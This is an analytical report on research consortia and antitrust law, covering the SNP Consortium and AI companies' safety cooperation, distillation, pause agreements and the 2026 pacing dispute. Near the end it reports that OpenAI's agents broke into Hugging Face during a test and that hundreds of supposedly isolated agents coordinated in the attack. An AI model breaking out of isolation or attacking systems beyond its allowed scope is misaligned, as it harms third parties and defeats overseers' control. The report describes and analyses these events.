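Celera controlled its data through contracts, not patents. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams asked whether patents on human genes had similar effects. They compared genes in successful American patent applications with genes in applications that failed. They also used differences in how strict patent examiners are. If one examiner grants 70% of applications and another grants 50% of very similar ones, some genes are patented only because of which examiner handled the application. Comparing these genes with similar unpatented ones avoids the bias that arises because companies try hardest to patent the most valuable genes.

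Both methods suggested that patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or product development. This differs from Williams's earlier result, but the two studies examined different kinds of control. A patent application normally becomes public, so anyone can read the sequence in it and copy it into a database. Scientists can also often ignore a patent while they do basic research, because owners seldom sue universities. Celera's customers, by contrast, had to sign an agreement before they saw the data and could not pass it on.

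This explanation is plausible, though neither study tests it directly. There may also be exceptions to the average. Myriad Genetics, for example, used its patents on two breast cancer genes to stop other laboratories from selling tests, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that natural human DNA was not patentable. For research consortia, the comparison suggests that secrecy and limits on sharing can do more damage than ownership, provided that the owner publishes its findings.

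### The drug companies' free map

The most common difference between people's genomes is a single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP (pronounced "snip"), a place where some people have one DNA letter and others have another. SNPs occur about once in every thousand letters. If a certain SNP is much more common in people with diabetes than in people without it, a gene that affects diabetes may lie nearby. A dense map of SNPs lets researchers search the whole genome for the causes of common diseases, or for reasons a drug works in some patients but not others.

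In the late 1990s it looked as if private companies would own such maps. Abbott Laboratories announced in 1997 that it would invest up to $45 million in Genset, a French biotechnology company, to build two SNP databases and patent the most promising markers. That September a council advising the NIH discussed how to prevent private ownership of the maps. Alan Williamson, a vice-president of the drug company Merck, led the discussion (Sturdy 2025, *The commercial roots of the genomic commons*). Merck had already paid university scientists to publish large numbers of gene fragments before biotechnology companies could patent them.

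The SNP Consortium began work in April 1999. Its ten founding companies were AstraZeneca, Bayer, Bristol-Myers Squibb, Glaxo Wellcome, Hoechst Marion Roussel, Hoffmann-La Roche, Novartis, Pfizer, Searle and SmithKline Beecham, and the Wellcome Trust was the eleventh member. Under the plan it presented to the NIH that July (The SNP Consortium, 1999), each company would pay $2 million in the first year and $1 million in the second, and the Trust would pay $14 million, for a total of $44 million. The consortium aimed to find 300,000 SNPs in two years and map at least 150,000 of them. BioProcess Online (1999) reported that the main public database held only about 4,000 when the consortium began.

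The companies contracted out all the laboratory work. They paid the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, Washington University and the Sanger Centre to find the SNPs, and two other academic centres to map them and manage the data. The three main centres started with equal shares of the work and had quarterly targets. If one fell behind, the consortium could give its work to the others. Many of the ventures that Majewski studied had also contracted out their research.

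To find SNPs, the centres sequenced the same parts of the genome in DNA from 24 people of varied ancestry and looked for places where the letters differed. At first they could locate few of these places because much of the genome was still unknown. As the Human Genome Project published its draft, they could compare each new read with it, which revealed more SNPs and showed where they were. By July 2000 the consortium had found more than 140,000 SNPs, roughly on schedule, and had mapped 102,719, far more than it had expected by then. It then agreed with the project to sequence more DNA, which would also help close gaps in the draft, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Human Genome Project and SNP Consortium Announce Collaboration to Identify New Genetic* (2000).

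The consortium far exceeded its target. By November 2000 it had contributed just over a million candidate SNPs, and when laboratories checked about 1,600 of them, 95% proved genuine. It eventually released 1.8 million, at a cost of more than $50 million, according to *Openness as infrastructure*. That is roughly $28 per SNP, compared with nearly $150 in the original plan.

The consortium shares the credit for this with the Human Genome Project, whose public genome sequence it relied on heavily. The project had also found almost as many candidate SNPs by November 2000, simply by comparing overlapping clones. Without the drug companies, researchers would probably still have had several hundred thousand public markers by the end of that year. But those markers were densely clustered where clones overlapped, while the consortium's were spread more evenly, which made them more useful for searching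 the whole genome. Its record is still unusually clear for a research consortium, because it met a numerical target early and produced markers that outsiders could count and test.

### Why rivals paid for something everyone could use

The member companies and the sequencing centres saw the SNPs at the same time as everyone else. SEMATECH at first gave its members exclusive access and later stopped, but the SNP Consortium never offered it. It is surprising that ten drug companies paid, since any of them could have used the same map on the same day for free.

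The low cost of membership partly explains why companies funded a map that anyone could use for free. Russo observed in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms* that a company making the map alone would have spent tens of millions of dollars. Each member paid only $3 million toward research costing $44 million. Drug companies reportedly paid Celera at least $5 million a year for access to its data, so $3 million would have bought about seven months' access at most. The two databases differed, but the comparison shows that a member did not need to gain much from the free map to recover its money.

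That explains why a company would prefer the consortium to working alone. Fear of patents explains why it would pay its share instead of leaving the bill to others. Drug companies make their money from drugs, and a SNP is only a tool for finding them. If several small companies owned different parts of the map, a drug maker might need a licence from each before it could begin a study. Preventing this was one of the consortium's aims, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Consortium to map SNPs for clinical application*. A company that stayed out therefore risked not only a delay but also, if too few others paid, a map that somebody else owned.

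The members' earlier behaviour supports this explanation. In 1993 SmithKline Beecham paid $125 million for exclusive access to one biotechnology company's gene fragments, and in 1997 Bristol-Myers Squibb was reportedly planning its own SNP venture with two biotechnology companies. Both had been willing to buy private genetic data when they could get it ahead of their competitors, but by 1999 they preferred that nobody own such data. Sturdy concludes that the large drug companies were defending their position against biotechnology companies that might otherwise have gained power over them, rather than acting from public spirit. He is persuasive about their motives, but those motives did not make the map any less useful to university scientists.

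A few rules also discouraged free riding. A member could not withdraw unless the research fell short, and it paid two-thirds of its contribution in the first year. Members had votes on the board, so they could influence which work came first. The Wellcome Trust's $14 million reduced the amount the companies had to contribute, and its involvement may have reassured them that the project would go ahead. Even so, at least one likely beneficiary, Merck, seems to have stayed out. Its vice-president had led the discussion in 1997, but the company is not on the July 2000 list of members, though it had already spent at least $10 million on another kind of free genetic data. The consortium could tolerate a few such absences because use by non-members did not make the map less valuable to members.

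By July 2000 IBM, Motorola and Amersham Pharmacia Biotech had also joined. Amersham made sequencing machines, and all three could hope to sell equipment to researchers who used the map. Like the drug companies, whose private research became more valuable when SNPs were free, they expected to earn money from something other than the SNPs. The carmakers of the 1950s had also shared technology so that none could charge the others for it, but they had no other product that clean exhaust would help them sell.

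To keep the map free, the consortium held SNPs back until it had mapped them. If it had published each SNP as soon as it found one, as the Bermuda rules would have required, another company might have worked out where it lay and applied for a patent. The consortium released the mapped SNPs in batches, at first every three months and later every month. Meanwhile, it filed provisional patent applications to prove when it had made each discovery. It planned to turn these into a kind of official registration that stops others from patenting the same thing but gives the owner no right to charge for it. By 2005, Sturdy reports, even the most confident commercial competitors had concluded that they might as well publish their SNPs too.

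### The consortium's position under antitrust law

In April 1999, within days of its public launch, the SNP Consortium registered under the American cooperation law as extended in 1993, and it did not need a special exemption. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1999) names the members and states their purpose, which was to make a freely available SNP map with "shared financial risk" and without duplicating work. The government published the notice in October, almost six months after the filing. Registration gave the members the law's usual protections of liability limited to actual damages and review under the rule of reason.

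Large drug companies acting together could still have faced a complaint. They were the main customers for private SNP databases, and they had jointly paid for a free substitute, which was bound to hurt companies such as Genset. If a database company had proved that illegal conduct caused it a loss of $45 million, the amount Abbott had planned to invest, treble damages would have come to $135 million, about three times the consortium's budget. Registration would have reduced that to $45 million plus interest and legal costs.

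The complaint would probably have failed. The carmakers had agreed on what they would pay for outsiders' patents, but The SNP Consortium's stated membership terms did not stop a drug company from buying a private database or building its own. The consortium added to the supply of research and gave its results to members' competitors on equal terms. Its work also ended well before the development of any product its members sold. Like the carmakers, its members agreed to coordinate their public statements, but they set no common date before which a company could not use the map, and they had nothing to gain from delay.

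## Cooperation among frontier AI companies

Companies that train the most capable AI models have tested each other's products, exchanged some information about threats, and begun to discuss slowing development. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which some reports still call xAI. American antitrust law probably allows most joint testing but is less clear about some kinds of information sharing. An agreement to slow development would be much riskier, because a court could find it illegal whatever its purpose.

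### Joint research and testing

The companies' main joint body is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the Forum's fund for independent safety research and its voluntary arrangement for exchanging information. The Forum announced the arrangement in March 2025 but has published very little about how it works. SpaceXAI and smaller AI companies are not members, according to Schnabel and Crane.

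In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models. A competitor's tests can reveal dangerous behaviour that a developer's own tests miss. But the two companies concentrated on models they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests they may have feared that sharing unreleased models would draw antitrust scrutiny. They also had a commercial reason not to share them, since an unreleased model would show a rival what it would soon be competing against. A released model reveals less, because any customer can study it, but the public is already using it by the time the rival tests it.

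Companies that cooperate only on testing have a good case under current law. Courts would probably judge a genuine safety project under the rule of reason, and Felstead thinks a well-drafted one could qualify for the protections of the 1984 and 1993 laws. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over new exemptions suggests. Anthropic nonetheless asked the government in 2024 to clarify what safety cooperation the law permits.

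### Why the cooperation laws fit fast work poorly

Suppose a researcher at one company discovers that a certain phrase makes its model explain how to build a weapon. She suspects that the phrase also works on a rival's model, and the most useful thing she can do is phone the rival at once. But the companies have no contract, membership list or research plan to put in a notice, so the limit on damages would not cover her call.

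The rule of reason applies even without a notice, but only if the call counts as joint research, and a company lawyer would want to settle that first. Schnabel and Crane report that such reviews take long enough to deter busy researchers from asking. Business review letters from the Justice Department and similar opinions from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) often take months.

Companies could solve part of the problem by registering a permanent venture in advance, for a purpose such as testing for dangerous capabilities. That would suit a few companies that test each other's models regularly. It would be less useful for warning a company outside the venture, and it would not cover an agreement to slow down, because the laws exclude restrictions on output from protection.

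In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The withdrawal made companies' lawyers more cautious, because they could no longer rely on the "safety zones" the guidelines had described for collaborations unlikely to harm competition. It did not make any form of cooperation illegal, since the guidelines, which did not mention AI, had never bound the courts. The agencies said the guidelines were based on outdated policy statements. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against withdrawing them.

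According to Schnabel and Crane, several respondents to the inquiry that the authorities opened in February 2026 asked for rules covering AI, including the research organisation RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center. Abbott's *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* responded to the inquiry's general question about what guidance competitors need. When Schnabel and Crane wrote, after July 2026, the authorities had still issued no guidance on AI security.

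It is unclear how much cooperation this uncertainty has prevented. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour, companies' lawyers were unlikely to allow significant cooperation between ordinary employees. That prediction was too strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models the next year, after the guidelines had been withdrawn. Schnabel and Crane call antitrust fears a central obstacle, but part of their evidence is off-the-record remarks by employees. They concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also prevent cooperation.

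### Sharing information about threats

The clearest example of a shared threat is distillation, in which a developer sends large numbers of questions to a competitor's model and trains its own model on the answers. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that Chinese laboratories were doing this on an industrial scale. A White House official said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Chinese developers often release their models for anyone to download and alter, so users can remove any safeguards.

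Companies can detect distillation more easily by sharing information. Suppose a laboratory opens 300 accounts with each of three companies and keeps each account's use low enough to avoid a check. To each company, the accounts look like 300 ordinary customers. If the companies compare network addresses and the timing of questions, they may discover that one group controls all 900 accounts. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has identified details like these that companies could usefully share.

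Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that antitrust law had made its members cautious even about discussing ways to detect distillation, and that they had not yet discussed countermeasures at all. He also said that American models' lead over foreign ones had fallen from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six months, partly because of distillation. Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from a change in the law, but his testimony is better evidence than a general complaint about uncertainty because he described a specific conversation that they had avoided.

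Schnabel and Crane accept that current law presumably allows some sharing of information about AI security. Warning a competitor about an attack is very different from telling it next month's prices. The antitrust risk grows when companies act on the information together. If three companies compare suspicious accounts and then all refuse the same customer, the customer may accuse them of a boycott.

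Companies once faced the same difficulty with ordinary cybersecurity. In April 2014 the antitrust authorities said they did not see antitrust law as an obstacle to legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Companies remained uncertain, and in December 2015 Congress passed a law that exempted such sharing. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that this law already covers some AI research, but Schnabel and Crane think it does not cover the new risks. In April 2026 the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation.

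OpenAI and Anthropic have coordinated on one urgent threat without waiting for a new law. On 5 December 2026, they announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had told the American government first. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that both companies would finish moving to newer encryption standards in the first half of 2027.

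Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was real and concerned algorithms in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The companies coordinated the announcement but not the research behind it, and they did not explain how much they had told each other. Neither company lost sales by issuing a joint warning, so it was a much easier kind of cooperation than a joint delay would be.

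### What the law makes of an agreement to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow or pause its work if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. A company that stopped alone would mainly let its competitors take the lead. A 2023 open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory stopped.

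Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more detailed scheme in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop working on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. They would resume once they had investigated the danger and met agreed safety standards. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) compares the legal risk of three versions of the scheme.

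| How the pause works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the companies have made no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and orders pauses | Easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The companies promise each other that they will pause | High, because a court may see an agreement to restrict output, which is usually illegal per se |

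A company will not pause unless it trusts its competitors to pause too, so it wants firm promises, inspections and penalties. Those terms would make the pause easier to attack in court, because they would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement. Even if a court applied the rule of reason, the companies might lose, because the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

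Less drastic agreements face similar problems. An executive order in 2026 asked companies to give the government a voluntary 30-day review of new models before release. A company that alone offered 90 days could lose two months of sales to a competitor. If all the companies agreed to offer 90 days, none would fall behind, but they would have agreed to delay their products, much as the carmakers had agreed on common dates for exhaust controls. Schnabel and Crane see the same difficulty in an agreement to release powerful models only to trusted customers at first.

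### The dispute over pace, September to December 2026

The argument became public on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower progress. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress had become drastically faster since the summer. The second was that in July, during a test, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet.

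He did not ask companies to stop training models. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones.

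Amodei knew that the second step raised antitrust problems, and asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that governments would only have to permit the discussions, not take part in them. An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe, where the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

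Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Musk replied, "Dario is right". Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for several weeks.

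On 18 September four consumers filed a class action, Buist v. Anthropic, in a federal court in California. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want treble damages and an order to end the agreement. Their complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance. They also argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk.

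The lawsuit challenges an alleged agreement among the companies to coordinate the slowdown, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are false or object to companies asking the government for regulation. The plaintiffs allege that subscriptions became less valuable. If ten million people paid $20 a month and slower progress made the service worth 5% less to them, they would lose $120 million in a year, and treble damages would come to $360 million. To collect anything, however, the plaintiffs would have to show how good the models would otherwise have been.

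The companies may be able to answer the suit with their earlier statements. Amodei had presented Anthropic's commitment on evaluators as unilateral, and Altman could copy it without making an agreement. Competitors often respond to each other's public decisions, which is not illegal in itself. Lehane's remark is more awkward because it confirms that the companies had been working together. But they could have worked together on safety without agreeing on how fast to improve their products, and Amodei's essay described limits on pace as something they still had to arrange. The plaintiffs therefore seem to have better evidence of talks than of an agreed slowdown.

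On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. These commitments concern how companies supervise their work and don't address its pace. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

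The administration was much less friendly to an antitrust exemption for slowing AI development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. A "moat" is business slang for anything that protects a company from competitors. Amodei had called for a narrow waiver, so either the companies' requests had grown or the two sides described them differently.

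Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), five weeks before Democrats were due to take control of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that federal AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans. Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would control the pace of frontier development more generally.

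This approach could avoid much of the antitrust problem. Felstead had pointed out in June that companies obeying a law that orders them to stop are plainly not conspiring. Amodei also wanted AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new rules (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He was discussing harm from AI, not antitrust damages, so this does not contradict his earlier request for a waiver.

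Anthropic took some steps alone. It delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It also planned to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The exact figure depends heavily on the forecasters' model, but the estimate supports Anthropic's view that one company can do little by itself.

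### What the Schiff-Banks bill would exempt

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill on AI cooperation, on 23 July, before the argument over Amodei's essay. Two members of the House, one from each party, joined them. The bill would go further than the laws of 1984 and 1993, because qualifying cooperation would not violate antitrust law at all. It contains one exemption for sharing and another for delay.

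| | Sharing | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| What companies could do together | Exchange information, software, hardware, data, staff and other resources | Delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI |
| Permitted purpose | Studying, preventing or reducing a listed risk | Reducing a listed risk |
| Notice to the Justice Department | None | In writing and in advance, stating the risk and the scope of the restriction |
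| Express exclusion of price fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts and exchanges of prices or costs | Yes | No |

Although the exemption lacks an exclusion for delays, it would not permit companies to fix prices, because it covers only limits on AI itself. The drafters may have left the exclusion out because a joint decision to withhold a model from certain customers could look like a boycott. That is a sensible reason, but it leaves courts to decide how far companies could go in withholding models together.

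The bill lists six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation, development or use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help in making or using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down AI
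- AI that improves itself, or helps other AI to do so, in a way that creates one of these dangers
- unauthorised access that creates one of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries

Unemployment is not on the list, so companies could not use the exemption to agree on a slowdown that would give workers time to adjust. Amodei's September essay, however, counts serious economic disruption among AI's risks.

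A company would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk. The bill allows other motives to play only an insubstantial part. Suppose Alder, now an AI company, agrees with Birch to delay new models for three months because of a weapons risk. If Alder's next model was not ready anyway, a plaintiff could argue that Alder mainly wanted to stop Birch from getting ahead. Alder would have to prove otherwise, and if it failed, it could owe treble damages.

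Companies that received information would also need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop cooperation that did not qualify. It could stop even honest cooperation if it showed that the arrangement would probably increase the listed risks overall, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

The public would not see the notices of planned delays, whereas under the 1984 law the government publishes the members and purpose of each registered venture. Secrecy makes sense when a notice describes a dangerous, unfixed flaw. But it would also keep customers and competitors from learning that companies had agreed to hold back a product, even though the bill preserves private suits over conduct that does not qualify.

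If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### An exemption, guidance, or neither

Supporters of a safe harbour argue that companies need certainty before they will cooperate. In his March article for the legal website Lawfare, Felstead proposed either a new exemption like the one for cybersecurity or an amendment to the 1984 law. The amendment would permit limits on output only when a specific danger appeared, such as a newly discovered weakness in a model. The process would have to be transparent, temporary and open to review. He does not want a general exemption for AI companies. Schnabel and Crane favour the Schiff-Banks bill. They had earlier drafted their own proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors.

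Guidance from the antitrust authorities would give companies less protection than legislation, since companies would remain subject to antitrust law. But the authorities could write it without Congress and revise it as the technology changed. Some who asked for guidance, including Schnabel and Crane, also want legislation, but there is a good case for guidance alone for joint tests and warnings about attacks. Much of that work is probably legal already, so lawyers may need only a clear statement that the authorities agree.

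Guidance would do less for companies that want to slow down. It would not bind courts, state governments or private plaintiffs, such as those who brought the Buist case. If an agreement to delay products is illegal per se, the authorities can decline to prosecute it but cannot make it legal.

Critics think an antitrust exemption would mainly protect the leading companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one "a ruse". They accept safety talks but want them structured so that they do not depend on the exemption the companies seek. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation while seeking exemptions that would let them limit development.

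In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader may gain if everyone slows down, because its competitors have less chance to overtake it. Amodei's first essay gives this criticism some support, since he wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

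He may still have been sincere, since a leading company that slows down gives up the chance to extend its lead, and Anthropic delayed its next model without a promise from anyone else. But a court or regulator cannot easily separate concern about danger from a wish to avoid competition, because the same agreement serves both. The case for protecting urgent warnings is therefore much stronger than the case for letting companies set their own joint pace. For a joint slowdown, a law that sets the limits would be safer than an exemption that lets the companies choose the terms.

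### Who gains and who can check

Little direct evidence shows who has gained from shared safety work. In principle, a company that learns of a dangerous flaw from a competitor avoids the work of finding it and may prevent an accident. Smaller companies could gain most from shared computing power or tests they cannot afford, but they are outside the Forum. Amodei claims that competitors adopt Anthropic's safety practices after job candidates cite them as a reason for choosing Anthropic. That is plausible, but companies can copy published practices to attract staff without a joint project.

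Companies have withheld some of what would be most useful to each other. OpenAI and Anthropic concentrated their 2025 tests on released models, the Forum's members had not discussed how to counter distillation, and the two companies withheld their methods when they announced the cryptographic weaknesses. They had good reason to withhold those methods from the public, because criminals could use them. But a company that refuses tests of its unreleased models is partly protecting its commercial lead.

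Embedded evaluators are the most serious attempt so far to let outsiders check what companies do. Anthropic plans to give them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. They would examine training methods as well as finished models, report incidents, and verify whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by the end of November.

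Outside investigators can learn a good deal when a company gives them access. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face. In August 2026 it reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack. But AI evaluators lack the legal powers of bank supervisors and depend on a voluntary commitment that a company could withdraw.

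Checking a joint slowdown would be harder than checking one company. Evaluators would need access to every participant, a common definition of what each had promised to stop, and a way to detect concealed training. Someone would also have to decide when a pause should begin and end. Felstead warns that these are difficult technical problems and that participants would have strong incentives to cheat. Evaluators inside American companies could not tell what Chinese laboratories were doing. On China, Amodei could point only to a planned hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents when he addressed the problem in November.
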